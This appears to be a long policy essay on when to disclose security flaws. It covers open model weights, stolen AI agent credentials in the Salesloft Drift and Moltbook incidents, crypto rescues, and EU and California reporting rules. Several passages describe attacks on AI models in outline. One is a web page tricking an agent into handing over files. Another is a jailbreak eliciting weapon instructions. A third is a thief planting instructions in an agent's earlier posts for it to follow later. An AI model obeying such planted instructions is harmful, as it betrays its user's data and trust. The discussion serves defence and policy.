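### When the maker gave the weights away

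A company that deliberately publishes a model's weights has the same problem when someone later finds a flaw in the model. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes an earlier International AI Safety Report's point that nobody can roll back all the copies of a model once people can download it.

How bad this is depends on whom the flaw hurts. If a flaw lets a malicious web page trick an AI agent into handing over its user's files, the people running the old copy are the potential victims. They have good reason to switch to a corrected version, so ordinary coordinated disclosure suits this case well. But if the flaw is that the model explains how to make a nerve agent, the people who want that explanation will keep the old version on purpose. A corrected release doesn't protect anyone from them, and they can learn from a public warning which version to keep.

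For that second kind of harm, the safeguard has to be in place before release. Safety training added at the end is a poor candidate. O'Brien and colleagues quote research finding that it typically leaves a model's underlying abilities intact beneath a thin "wrapper", and that a little more training can revive them. They instead filter dangerous material out of the data from which the model first learns, so that there is less to revive. This would also limit the damage if someone stole a closed model, but it can't help with copies that people already have. Filtering also suits pathogens better than software flaws, because a model that learned nothing about software flaws would be a poor programmer.

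Releasing a model openly has benefits that theft lacks. The senators who criticised Meta acknowledged that open access lets a larger community find and fix weaknesses. Businesses that build on an open model can also act on a warning. A stolen model has no honest users to warn, so publicity about it is less useful.

### Do leaked models stop mattering?

People often argue that a leaked model soon becomes obsolete, and history partly supports this. In early 2023, LLaMA was impressive for a model that people could run themselves, beating OpenAI's GPT-3 on all 20 tasks in Meta's tests. Within five months, Meta had released a better version for anyone to download. The Mistral model attracted attention because it came close to GPT-4, then the strongest model by most measures, but free models have long since overtaken both. If Anthropic is right about how soon rivals will match Mythos Preview, a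 stolen copy of a leading model would lose much of its advantage within about a year.

The reply is strongest for harms that depend on being ahead of the defenders. A stolen model that finds software flaws is most dangerous while nobody else can find them. As defenders get better models, they find and fix the same flaws, and the stolen model remains useful only against systems that are patched slowly. A thief with a year's head start could still do enormous damage, so even here the argument supports delaying thieves more than worrying less about theft.

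People can do many kinds of harm without the newest model. The senators reported that LLaMA would write a note pretending to be someone's son in need of money, which ChatGPT refused to do. Newer models would write a better note, but a fraudster could still use LLaMA's today because the victim only has to believe it once.

Weapons are the more serious case. A leaked model that can guide someone through making a chemical weapon can still do so after a more capable model comes out, because the chemistry hasn't changed. If the newer models' safeguards hold, and if openly released models never learned the dangerous material, the stolen copy could remain the best source of such help for years. It becomes less important only when another model that is at least as capable and equally unguarded becomes available, which may be worse than the leak.

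Openly released models could bring that day closer. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* quotes researchers who think China's embrace of such models is closing its gap with the United States. A company deciding how long to keep a theft private could therefore regularly check what people can already download. As long as no freely available model gives the same dangerous help, the company still has a reason not to publicize the stolen copy, even if the model is old.

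## When agent credentials are stolen, can defenders act before users are told?

Defenders can often act first, because a stolen agent credential stops working once its issuer revokes it, unlike leaked weights. This lets them end the exposure before they announce anything, which neither Coinkite nor the PHP developers could do. If only the user can cancel a key, however, defenders have to tell the user before the exposure can end.

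### What a thief can do with an agent's key

An AI agent that answers its user's mail needs the mail provider's permission. Under OAuth, a widely used standard for this, the user logs in once and approves the connection. The provider then gives the agent an access token, a string of characters that the agent sends with each request. Access tokens often expire within hours, so the agent may also get a refresh token, which it can exchange for new access tokens without asking the user again. Other services issue an API key, a simpler credential that typically works until someone cancels it. An agent that changes code or makes payments holds similar credentials for the code site or the payment service.

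An online service checks an agent's credential, not who is sending it. Anyone with a copy can therefore do whatever the user authorized the agent to do, such as read email, change source code or spend money. The thief usually doesn't need the user's password or the login code sent to the user's phone, because the user already entered both when connecting the agent.

404 Media's *Exposed Moltbook Database Let Anyone Take Control of Any AI Agent* quotes the security researcher Jamieson O'Reilly as saying that "every useful capability is also an attack surface". In Gizmodo's *It Turns Out ‘Social Media for AI Agents’ Is a Security Nightmare*, he describes a danger specific to agents, some of which read their own earlier posts and trust them. A thief who controls such an agent's account can post instructions for it to follow later. Cancelling the stolen key stops the thief from adding more instructions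 but doesn't remove the old ones.

Attackers have begun to automate the search for credentials. Microsoft's *Threat actors use agentic AI tooling to find and abuse exposed secrets* (2026) describes AI agents that searched GitHub for OAuth secrets and then used them inside the organisations that owned them. Hackers also steal AI access tokens to run models at someone else's expense (Arghire, *AI-Linked Breaches Mount as WorkOS, Northflank, Trigger.dev Disclose Hacks*, 2026).

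### Revoke first, then tell

After a theft, defenders first have to find every credential the thief could have copied, not just those that show signs of misuse, because a thief may hold a thousand tokens and have used only ten. The issuer should then cancel all the exposed credentials at once. A thief notices when a token stops working, so cancelling a few at a time warns them that the rest will soon be cancelled too.

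The issuer should provide new credentials only after someone has fixed the flaw that exposed the old ones, or the thief may steal the new ones too. Defenders can then search the logs for what the thief did, tell affected users what they found, and inform the public last.

Announcing the theft first would start a race like the one wallet owners faced. If one thief has the tokens, the news gives the thief a reason to use or sell them quickly. If the tokens are still in an open database, the news also attracts anyone else who can find the database. Cloudflare (2025) found that an intruder with a stolen token copied the text of its customer support cases in just over three minutes. At that pace, a thief could rob nearly 20 companies an hour one at a time, or use a program to rob many at once.

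Unlike a silent fix, revoking stolen credentials can't stay secret for long, because users notice when their agents stop working. Defenders who revoke them before telling users can keep it secret for hours or days at most, but that is enough if the stolen tokens already no longer work.

The main cost is the interruption. In November 2026 a breach at Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency payments, exposed live tokens and led to service shutdowns, according to The Hacker News' *Chainalysis Breach Exposes All Users' Credentials, Forces Shutdown of Key Services* (2026). (The Hacker News is a security news site, not the forum Hacker News.)

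Defenders can also lose evidence by acting hastily. Revoking a stolen token stops them from seeing what the thief is after, and rebuilding a system in a hurry may wipe its logs. Defenders can copy the logs first, but leaving the token working to watch the thief is rarely worth the risk when a thief can copy a company's support records in three minutes.

### Salesloft Drift, August 2025

Drift, an AI chat agent owned by the sales software company Salesloft, talks to visitors on companies' websites. It held tokens for its customers' accounts at other services, such as Salesforce, where many companies keep customer records and support requests. According to Salesloft's *Trust Center*, an intruder got into the company's GitHub account in March 2025, later reached Drift's cloud systems and took the tokens. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 organisations that might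 be affected.

| Date (2025) | Event |
|---|---|
| 8–18 August | The intruder copies data from customers' Salesforce accounts |
| 20 August | Salesloft and Salesforce revoke Drift's Salesforce tokens, and Salesloft publishes a notice |
| 23 August | Cloudflare and PagerDuty learn that the theft affected them |
| 26 August | Google publishes its account of the thefts |
| 27 August | Salesloft says that all Drift connections could be affected |
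| 28 August | Google announces that it has revoked the tokens for Drift Email |
| 2 September | Cloudflare notifies its own customers |
| 5 September | Salesloft takes Drift offline |
| 16 September | Drift returns |

Salesloft revoked the Salesforce tokens on the day it published its notice, so readers of the notice could not rush to use them. But the thefts had begun 12 days before the notice and had apparently stopped two days before it, so the revocation mainly protected customers in case the thieves returned.

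The first notice also wrongly said that customers who hadn't connected Drift to Salesforce were unaffected. Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, report that the intruder had also taken tokens for Drift Email and used them on 9 August to get into a very small number of accounts on Google Workspace, Google's email and document service for organisations. Google revoked those tokens itself and then notified the accounts' administrators.

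For about eight days after the first revocation, the intruder knew that someone had discovered the theft, but still had working tokens for some people's email. Larsen and colleagues describe no use of the email tokens after 9 August, which may have been luck. The software company Elastic received no notice that the theft had affected it, but investigated anyway and found one exposed email account.

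Salesloft could not cancel every credential itself. Some customers had connected Drift to other services with API keys, which only the customer could cancel, at the service that had issued them. Salesloft asked these customers to do so on 27 August (Parekh, *Salesloft's Drift Integration Security Incident Impacting Some PagerDuty Salesforce Data*, 2025) and extended its warning to all Drift connections the same day (Sophos, *Advisory*, 2025). This was a week after the first revocation had alerted the intruder. It would probably have been better for Salesloft to ask every customer with such a key on 20 August to replace it, even though nobody yet knew whether the intruder had taken those keys too.

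A public notice is also easy to overlook. Cloudflare is a security company that used Drift, but it had no indication on 20 August that Salesloft's action might concern it. It began responding three days later, when Salesforce and Salesloft contacted it directly. The intruder had deleted the record of the main export, but Cloudflare reconstructed the theft from the remaining logs.

The stolen support cases contained more credentials, because customers sometimes paste keys into a request for help. Cloudflare found 104 of its own tokens in the text, replaced each one immediately, and saw no sign of misuse. It told customers on 2 September. PagerDuty, which alerts technicians to outages, also revoked the keys it found in its own support cases and contacted their owners.

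Telling customers later about Cloudflare's own tokens did no apparent harm. But the same cases could contain passwords and keys for other companies' services, which Cloudflare could not cancel. Customers heard about those 16 days after the theft. A short notice about them would have been worthwhile even while Cloudflare was still searching the text for its own tokens.

The response disrupted a lot of legitimate work. As a precaution, Salesforce disconnected Salesloft's main product as well as Drift, although Salesloft said there was no sign of malicious activity in the main product. Sales staff could no longer move records between Salesforce and Salesloft. Drift was offline for 11 days, and its chat agent disappeared from customers' websites.

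The shutdown may still have been necessary. Mandiant, the Google-owned security firm that investigated the breach, dates the intrusion from 22 March to 5 September, the day Drift went offline. If the intruder still had some access until then, revoking the Salesforce tokens on 20 August cut off only one way to misuse Drift.

### Moltbook, January and February 2026

Moltbook is a site where AI agents post and comment while people mostly watch. It opened on 28 January 2026, and its founder, Matt Schlicht, said that AI had written all of its code. Each agent gets an API key, and Okta's *Agents run amok* explains that anyone with that key can post as the agent. Within days, O'Reilly and the security company Wiz independently found that outsiders could read the site's database. The database held keys for 1.5 million agents belonging to about 17,000 people.

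According to Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook*, Wiz reported the flaw at 22:06 UTC on 31 January, and Moltbook closed off the agents' keys 83 minutes later. Wiz then found further gaps, including one that let outsiders edit posts, and Moltbook had closed them all by 01:00. Wiz published its findings on 2 February, the day Fortune (2026) reported them. 404 Media had published earlier, but it reported that the exposed database had already been closed.

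O'Reilly had more trouble reaching Moltbook's founders. He spent several hours trying, according to BeyondMachines' *Researcher Reports that AI Social Network Moltbook Leaks All AI Agent Authentication*. The AI Times' *Moltbook Database Exposed* (2026), from a small and little-known news site, reports that he then posted publicly that the entire database was unprotected. If the database was still open at that moment, thieves could learn from the post that there were keys to collect. The post may also have helped him get an answer, since he eventually reached Schlicht through social media.

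Closing the database stopped new thefts but left any copied keys working. Moltbook could not simply cancel all 1.5 million keys, because agents had no other way to prove who they were, and the site had no login page or password recovery for their owners. O'Reilly suggested letting agents exchange old keys for new ones during a grace period, or emailing new keys to the owners.

A thief with a copied key could make the exchange first and lock out the owner. Email is safer, provided nobody altered the stored addresses while the database was open. It isn't clear what Moltbook did. O'Reilly told Gizmodo that he assumed the old keys still worked and that Schlicht had stopped responding, while other accounts say Moltbook went offline and reset all the keys.

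The open database also exposed keys for outside services that agents had sent each other in private messages. Some were OpenAI keys, which OpenAI could cancel but Moltbook could not. The makers of the coding tool OpenCode had a similar problem in October 2026. The Hacker News' *OpenCode Console Breach May Have Exposed OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google API Keys* (2026) reports that a breach may have exposed AI providers' keys belonging to 1.4% of users, and that it led to revocation notices. A service that stores other companies' keys should arrange in advance how to send those companies a list of exposed keys, so they can cancel them before the news gets out.

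### How long do leaked keys keep working?

Many owners never cancel a leaked key. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) counted 28.65 million new credentials in public code on GitHub in 2025, up 34% in a year. About 1.28 million of them were for AI services, up 81%. Of the keys from 2022 that the company had confirmed as valid, 64% still worked in January 2026, as did 77% of those from 2025.

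These figures suggest that owners who cancel a leaked key usually do so within about a year, and that those who haven't by then rarely do. According to GitGuardian, nearly 70% of the 2022 keys still worked in January 2025, so only about one in 12 of those stopped working during the following year. In the simple race, that corresponds to r of about 0.00025 per day, compared with 0.016 for organisations patching their software. Even if attackers tried only 0.2% of the keys each day, they would reach almost 90% of them before the owners cancelled them. Some of the keys may give access to nothing valuable, and GitGuardian sells tools for finding leaked keys, but cancellation is clearly very slow. The company attributes the delay to teams' fear of causing an outage by replacing a key that a running service depends on.

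Issuers can make that decision for the owner. GitHub scans public code for keys in formats that participating companies have registered, and alerts the issuer when it finds one. The issuer can then cancel the key within minutes and tell the owner afterwards. This is easy to justify for a key in public code, since anyone can already copy it. The high share of old keys that still work suggests that many issuers either don't take part or only warn the owner.

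Automatic scanning would not have found the tokens stolen from Drift, because the intruder didn't post them in public code. Many credentials also have no recognisable format. GitGuardian estimates that 46% of critical credentials can't be tested automatically to see if they still work. It also estimates that about 28% of incidents start outside code, in places such as chat and project management tools.

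A credential that expires offers some protection even if nobody notices the theft. After the Drift breach, Cloudflare began to replace the secrets for its connected services every week, so a thief who steals one at a random moment can use it for three and a half days on average. Weekly replacement might have interrupted the intruder, who first entered Cloudflare's Salesforce account on 12 August and made the main export on 17 August, but a faster thief would still have had plenty of time to export the data.

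Tokens that last an hour are better, but only if the thief doesn't also get the refresh token. In the Drift breach, the thief got the refresh token too. Accepting a token only from the network addresses the agent normally uses would help more. All genuine Drift traffic came from a known list of addresses, so a customer that enforced the list could have blocked the intruder even though the token was valid.

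### May a stranger act for the owner?

An issuer that cancels a token withdraws a permission it granted. The user loses time but no property, and can reconnect the agent. The issuer should still consider what will stop working. If an agent orders medicines for a hospital, it may be better to block large payments immediately and call the hospital before cancelling the agent's other permissions.

A stranger who finds someone else's property exposed has no such authority, but cryptocurrency specialists have sometimes taken the property to keep it from thieves. In July 2017 a thief used a flaw in shared Ethereum wallets made by Parity to steal about $30 million. Volunteers known as the White Hat Group then used the same flaw to empty other vulnerable wallets before the thief could, and later returned the money in repaired wallets. The flaw was in the wallets' program and the owners' keys were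 still secret, so it was clear who should get the money back.

Rescuers were less successful in July 2023, when thieves attacked pools of money on Ethereum. The pools ran on code produced by faulty old versions of a programming tool called Vyper. Its developers had fixed the fault in 2021 without realising what it meant for projects already in use. Chen, who took part in the rescue, writes in *Vyper hack timeline* that the rescuers understood the problem within about an hour of the first theft and deleted their public messages about it. Two hours later, with rumours spreading, they published a list of the affected Vyper versions. They also wrote their own exploit to move the money to safety, but someone else emptied a large pool five minutes after a second rescuer shared a working version of it.

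The rescuers then tried to save what remained in that pool, but someone took it ten minutes before they could. Those funds later came back. Chen thinks publishing the affected versions so early made a real difference, and that another half hour could have saved $18 million. This is plausible, since the large theft came about three hours after the announcement. But thieves had emptied three other pools before the announcement, so they might have reached this one anyway.

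Chen also doubts whether the group should collect so much information about how to carry out a theft, because it has to trust everyone who sees it. More thorough preparation by the rescuers would make their work more useful to a dishonest member.

On 10 June 2026, Coinspect, the security firm behind the Ill Bloom warning, noticed that a thief who had worked out one owner's seed phrase had left $2.1 million of that owner's money untouched. According to The Hacker News, Coinspect could derive the key itself. It decided not to attempt a rescue, explaining that once a phrase is compromised, "possessing the key no longer proves legitimate ownership." Instead, it tried to warn the owner through exchanges that the address had used, but the alert came too late and the money was stolen.

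That is the main difference from the Parity rescue. A thief who has guessed a seed phrase can sign any message the owner can, so a rescuer holding the $2.1 million would have needed some other way to tell the owner from the thief. Exchange records might have provided one, but not quickly.

The law is another obstacle. Unciphered's *Responsible Rescue* says that moving assets without permission violates the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking. The company also argues that a rescue has to move every affected customer's assets at the same time, because moving them in stages could alert thieves. A lawful rescue would therefore need permission from a great many people whom nobody can identify, without thieves finding out. (Stewart Baker, whose pessimism about wallet warnings came up earlier, advised Unciphered.)

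There is still a good argument for acting, because the owner of the $2.1 million would almost certainly have preferred a long dispute with a security firm to losing everything. But if strangers could lawfully take any money they considered exposed, a thief who was caught could claim to be a rescuer who hadn't yet returned it. Coinspect's refusal was reasonable for a private firm acting alone, even though it turned out badly for the owner.

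Freezing the money would have been less drastic. It was in USDT, a digital dollar whose issuer, Tether, can block transfers from a given address. A freeze stops both the thief and the owner from moving the money while someone works out whose it is, and the rescuer never holds it. Projects that manage other people's funds can also give rescuers permission in advance by publishing the conditions under which they may take the funds and the address where they must send them.

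Researchers who find an agent credential rarely need to go that far, because they can report it to the issuer. They should be careful about testing it. Wiz changed a live post to prove that outsiders could edit Moltbook, and the repair then prevented Wiz from changing the post back. 404 Media tested the same weakness on O'Reilly's account, with his permission.

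## Who must be told, and how soon?

Someone who learns of a flaw can tell the people who can fix it, or governments, or affected users, or the public. A provider can repair its model, and an issuer can revoke a token. Governments can look for the attackers and warn hospitals and power companies. Users can protect themselves or stop using the product. The public includes rival makers, journalists and future customers, but also anyone who wants to attack.

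Recent laws in the EU and California set their firmest deadlines for telling governments. Users often have a weaker right to be told, or none, and the public may get only a summary. Even telling the people who can fix a flaw is usually a custom rather than a legal duty. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act will require a manufacturer that finds a flaw in a component to report it to whoever maintains it, as the European Commission explained in draft guidance in March 2026. But that duty starts in December 2027, 15 months after the duty to tell governments.

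### The EU's 24-hour clock

The Cyber Resilience Act covers hardware and software products sold in the EU. Its reporting duties took effect on 11 September 2026, and most of its other duties follow on 11 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026). The Act's text, on the EU's legal database EUR-Lex, requires manufacturers to report actively exploited vulnerabilities, which are flaws that a malicious actor has already used. They must also report severe incidents affecting a product's security, such as an attacker inserting malicious code into its update channel.

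| Report | Deadline | Main contents |
|---|---|---|
| Early warning | 24 hours after the maker becomes aware | The fact of the attack, and the EU countries where the product is available |
| Notification | 72 hours after the maker becomes aware | General nature of the problem, measures taken, and steps users can take |
| Final report on an exploited flaw | 14 days after a fix or workaround is available | Severity, impact, any known attackers, and details of the remedy |
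| Final report on a severe incident | One month after the notification | Severity, impact, likely cause, and measures taken |

The maker files each report once, on a platform run by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The report goes to ENISA and to the national incident response team of the country where the maker takes its security decisions. That team forwards it to its counterparts in the other EU countries where the product is available. ENISA's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) confirms that the platform opened on the day the duty began. The platform has no automated connection yet, so someone has to fill in a form before the deadline. ComplexDiscovery notes that the Act's fines seem to apply only from December 2027.

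The reporting deadline runs from when the maker has investigated and is reasonably certain that someone is exploiting the flaw, according to Jones Day's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026). Schutzwerk's *The new CRA guidance in practice* (2026) notes that a published exploit isn't enough if nobody has observed an attack. The duty to report also covers products sold years ago, including those the maker no longer supports.

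Under this definition, the failed attempts that Chainguard and the PHP Foundation argued about apparently don't count as exploitation. The PHP developers had no duty to report in any case, because organisations that look after free software without selling it are exempt until December 2027.

Once a maker knows of an exploited flaw or a severe incident, it must also inform the affected users, "and where appropriate all users", and tell them what they can do, though it has no deadline in hours. If it takes too long, the national team may inform them instead. Sorena's *FAQ item index* says that, under the Commission's draft guidance, this duty did not require makers to publish everything at once, especially where wider disclosure could increase the risk. A maker with a customer list can therefore warn its users privately. Coinkite had no such list, so a company in its position would have to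 warn everyone.

### When may officials keep a report to themselves?

A national team can delay forwarding a report to other countries, but only on narrow grounds. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2026/881* (2026) requires that the risks of sharing outweigh the benefits, and that restrictions on how recipients handle the report would not be enough. At least one of these conditions must also hold:

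- The maker expects to have a fix or other effective protection within 72 hours.
- The report contains enough information to build an exploit.
- The team can share enough for the other countries to protect themselves without the full report.
- The team learned of the flaw as an intermediary in a coordinated disclosure.

Most of these delays have a built-in end. If the promised fix doesn't arrive within 72 hours, the team has to forward the report. If the report is detailed enough for someone to build an exploit from it, the team can hold it until users have some effective protection, however long that takes. A team may also withhold a report from a single country if that country's team has been hacked or cannot keep reports confidential.

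Keeping details from ENISA is harder. The maker must state in its 72-hour notification that attacks have occurred in only one country, that sharing would harm that country's essential interests, or that sharing would create an imminent high risk. ENISA still learns which product is affected and the general nature of the exploit. That was a modest amount of information when legislators wrote the rule, but Chainguard found the PHP flaw in an evening with less, so the shortened report now needs nearly as much protection as the full one.

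### Should governments hold a list of unpatched flaws?

*Proposal 15.9.2022, Cyber Resilience Act* (2022) would have made manufacturers send ENISA details of a vulnerability within 24 hours. In October 2023, while the law was still a draft, 56 security experts from organisations including Google, Panasonic and Citizen Lab signed an open letter opposing this requirement, according to the digital rights group EFF.

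The R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter Urging Reconsideration of the Vulnerability Disclosure Requirements* (2023) made three main objections. Dozens of government agencies would get a live database of unpatched flaws, which thieves would want to steal. Intelligence services could use the flaws for spying, since nothing in the draft requirements forbade it. And researchers might stop reporting flaws to manufacturers if every report led to many government notifications. The signatories added that a skilled person can reconstruct a flaw just from knowing that it exists.

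They wanted legislators to drop the duty, or else to set the reporting deadline at 72 hours after a fix became public. They also asked for a ban on using reports for surveillance or attacks, and an exemption for flaws that researchers exploit in good faith.

The legislators kept the 24-hour deadline but changed many of the rules around it. The first report now needs hardly any technical detail. It goes to ENISA and one national team, and the rules let that team delay sharing it with others. Recipients must handle unpatched flaws on a need-to-know basis, and good-faith research is exempt. The legislators said they insisted on early reports because most products are sold across the whole EU, so a flaw under attack in one country threatens the others, and authorities need an overview to protect essential services.

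The experts did not get everything they wanted. Reports still arrive before there is a fix, and the articles on reporting do not ban the use of reports for espionage.

The resulting list would be short but useful to a thief, because every flaw on it is known to work in an attack. According to VulnCheck's figures, given earlier, about 114 flaws in the first half of 2026 were under attack on or before the day they received a public entry. If makers knew of all of them and needed two weeks to produce a fix, a rough estimate is that the platform would hold about nine unpatched flaws at any time.

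The risk of a leak also grows with the number of readers. If each party had a 1% chance of leaking the report, the invented figure used earlier for embargoes, sharing it with ENISA and all 27 EU countries would give about a 25% chance of at least one leak.

However, the duty covers only flaws that somebody is already exploiting, so secrecy has partly failed. Under the experts' alternative, a government might not learn of attacks on its hospitals until the manufacturer had finished a patch. Officials can do useful things before then, as they did before the PHP release. I think that justifies early reporting of exploited flaws, though not of every flaw. The lack of a ban on offensive use is much harder to justify, because a ban would not have hindered defenders.

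### Does the Act cover AI models?

The Act generally does not cover software that users only access remotely, according to Orrick. That would usually exempt a chatbot on a website. But a remote service counts as part of a product if the manufacturer developed it and the product could not perform one of its functions without it. The same chatbot might therefore be covered when people use it through a phone app. An AI agent installed on a user's computer more clearly falls under the Act.

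It's also unclear whether a jailbreak would be a reportable flaw. A jailbreak that makes an agent hand over its user's files looks like an ordinary security hole, but one that produces instructions for a weapon doesn't affect the user's device or data. The Commission has said it may issue guidance on how the Act overlaps with the EU's AI Act, which has its own reporting rules.

### Reports about AI incidents

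The AI Act requires companies that make the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, a part of the European Commission. This duty has applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce it since August 2026. Serious incidents include those that lead to a death, serious harm to health or property, or lasting disruption of critical infrastructure.

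A code of practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply, defines "undue delay" in days. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets its own deadlines for reporting what it calls "critical safety incidents".

| Rule | Event | First report due |
|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| EU code of practice | Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days |
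| EU code of practice | A death | 10 days |
| EU code of practice | Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |
| SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days |
| SB 53 | Critical safety incident with an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours |

The EU periods start when the company learns that its model was involved. The company must then send updates at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. Makers of high-risk AI systems, such as some used in hiring, will face a similar duty, but the EU has postponed the rules for those systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

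In California, companies normally report to the state's Office of Emergency Services. In the 24-hour cases, they must tell a suitable authority, such as the police. SB 53 counts the theft of model weights as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury. If a company's best model is stolen and nobody is killed or injured, the company could therefore have to tell the AI Office within five days but not have to tell California.

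Both systems keep reports confidential. The AI Act obliges officials to protect trade secrets and security interests. California exempts the reports from its public records law, although the Office of Emergency Services may pass them to the governor, legislators and federal agencies. Starting in 2027, the office must publish a yearly summary containing only anonymous, combined information. Neither set of incident-reporting rules requires the company to tell its users.

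These rules concern harm that has happened or is about to happen, so they would probably not have covered the jailbreak that Barton-Cooper reported to SpaceXAI in October 2025. He had shown what the model would do, but not that anyone had used it to hurt people. For the same reason, the rules would probably not cover most jailbreaks that researchers find, even the worst ones. Requiring companies to tell one government body about any confirmed universal jailbreak for mass-casualty weapons would close that gap, and the report could leave out the jailbreak's text.

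### A delay the company cannot grant itself

Under US securities law, by contrast, disclosure starts with the public. A rule the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted in 2023 required a listed company to announce a serious cyber incident within four business days of deciding that it mattered to investors. The company could leave out technical details if publishing them would hinder its response.

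Only the US attorney general could postpone the announcement, and only if publishing it would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety. The first delay could last up to 30 days, with an extension of up to 30 more. In extraordinary circumstances, a risk to national security could justify up to another 60 days. Any longer delay required an order from the SEC.

AT&T used this exception after learning in April 2024 that intruders had copied call and text records of nearly all its mobile customers. The Justice Department approved a delay in May and another in June, and AT&T told the public on 12 July, 12 weeks after it found out. Customers whose records had been stolen had to wait as long as investors did, which shows the drawback of even a well-supervised delay. But AT&T had to persuade someone outside the company that the delay served the public, and do so again a month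 later.

The SEC's rule exists to inform investors and would be a poor model for unpatched flaws, where four days may be too soon to say anything useful. But the rule also separates the company that wants the delay from the official who permits it, and that separation does carry over.

### What do users lose when nobody tells them?

Most arguments for secrecy are based on how many people get hurt. A secret fix that spares users an attack is good for them by that measure, but they can still object that somebody else decided which risks they would face.

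Some customers have more to lose from a flaw than others. A lawyer whose AI agent reads confidential mail might disconnect it on hearing of a possible flaw, while someone who uses the same agent to plan dinners would happily leave it running. The company can't tell these customers apart, so keeping the flaw secret takes the decision away from the people who know most about their own situation. Customers can also stop using a product without waiting for a patch, as owners of websites that ran on PHP found.

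A company can't tell millions of users about a flaw without attackers finding out, so a user who insists on hearing immediately is also asking the company to risk everyone else's safety. If asked in advance, most users would probably accept a short silence while the company prepares a repair. They would have less reason to accept silence that continues after the repair, or silence during a theft already under way.

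A user's claim to be told also depends on the flaw. It is strongest when the user's own data or money is exposed. Notion, for instance, could not disconnect from Fireworks until it heard of the breach. The claim is weakest when a jailbreak of a hosted model endangers strangers, because a user can't protect them by cancelling a subscription.

Companies also have reasons for secrecy unrelated to protecting users. News of a flaw drives away customers, invites lawsuits and can lower a share price. Uber went beyond delaying disclosure and concealed a breach. In 2016 intruders copied data about 57 million of its users and drivers, and the company paid them $100,000 in return for signed promises of silence. It made the payment through its bug bounty programme, so from outside it could have passed for an ordinary reward to helpful researchers. The public heard about the breach a year later. In 2022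 a jury convicted Uber's former security chief, Joe Sullivan, of obstructing a federal investigation and concealing a crime.

When a company says it is delaying a warning to protect users, outsiders can test that claim by asking what an attacker could still do with the news. If the company has revoked every stolen token or blocked the jailbreak, that may be very little, and the company should be able to say what danger remains. Keeping a flaw secret without preparing a fix is also a bad sign.

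### How to stop a delay from becoming permanent

A fixed end date is the simplest safeguard against indefinite secrecy. Voluntary embargoes on software flaws usually have one, but the secrecy terms in AI companies' jailbreak bounties do not. The date should apply to disclosing that the problem exists and how it affects users, but not automatically to the method. A leak of model weights can never be remedied, so a promise to publish once the problem is fixed would mean never publishing. A company could still tell people by a set date that someone has stolen a model and what the model can do.

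An end date that the company can move by itself is worth little, so a person or body outside the company, with some power to act, should know about the flaw early. The Cyber Resilience Act comes closest to this, since a national team can inform users when the manufacturer fails to. A team that holds back a report must also immediately give ENISA its reasons and say when it will share the report. An auditor the company hires and can dismiss would be a weaker check.

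An outsider can supervise a delay without knowing how the exploit works, which limits the damage if their information leaks. They need to know which product has the flaw, who could be hurt, whether attacks have begun, what the company is doing and when it plans to disclose the flaw. They should get more detail only if they doubt what the company tells them. Even the basic facts would need protection, as the PHP leak showed.

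The last safeguard is for the company to publish an account once the danger has passed. The account should say when the company learned of the flaw, told others and finished the fix, and why it waited. It doesn't need to include a working jailbreak or exploit. Cloudflare's account of the Drift thefts gave much of this information, and outsiders could use the dates to judge whether the company should have warned its customers sooner.

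Current law handles public disclosure unevenly. California's yearly summaries won't name companies, so readers won't be able to tell whether a product they use was involved. In the EU, ENISA adds repaired flaws to a public database, but only if the manufacturer agrees. From December 2027, manufacturers will also have to publish information about the flaws they fix. According to Sorena, they may delay this only in justified cases, until users have had a chance to install the patch. That rule gives users time to act and still requires the company to disclose the flaw, but it won't help users of a hosted model that falls outside the Act.
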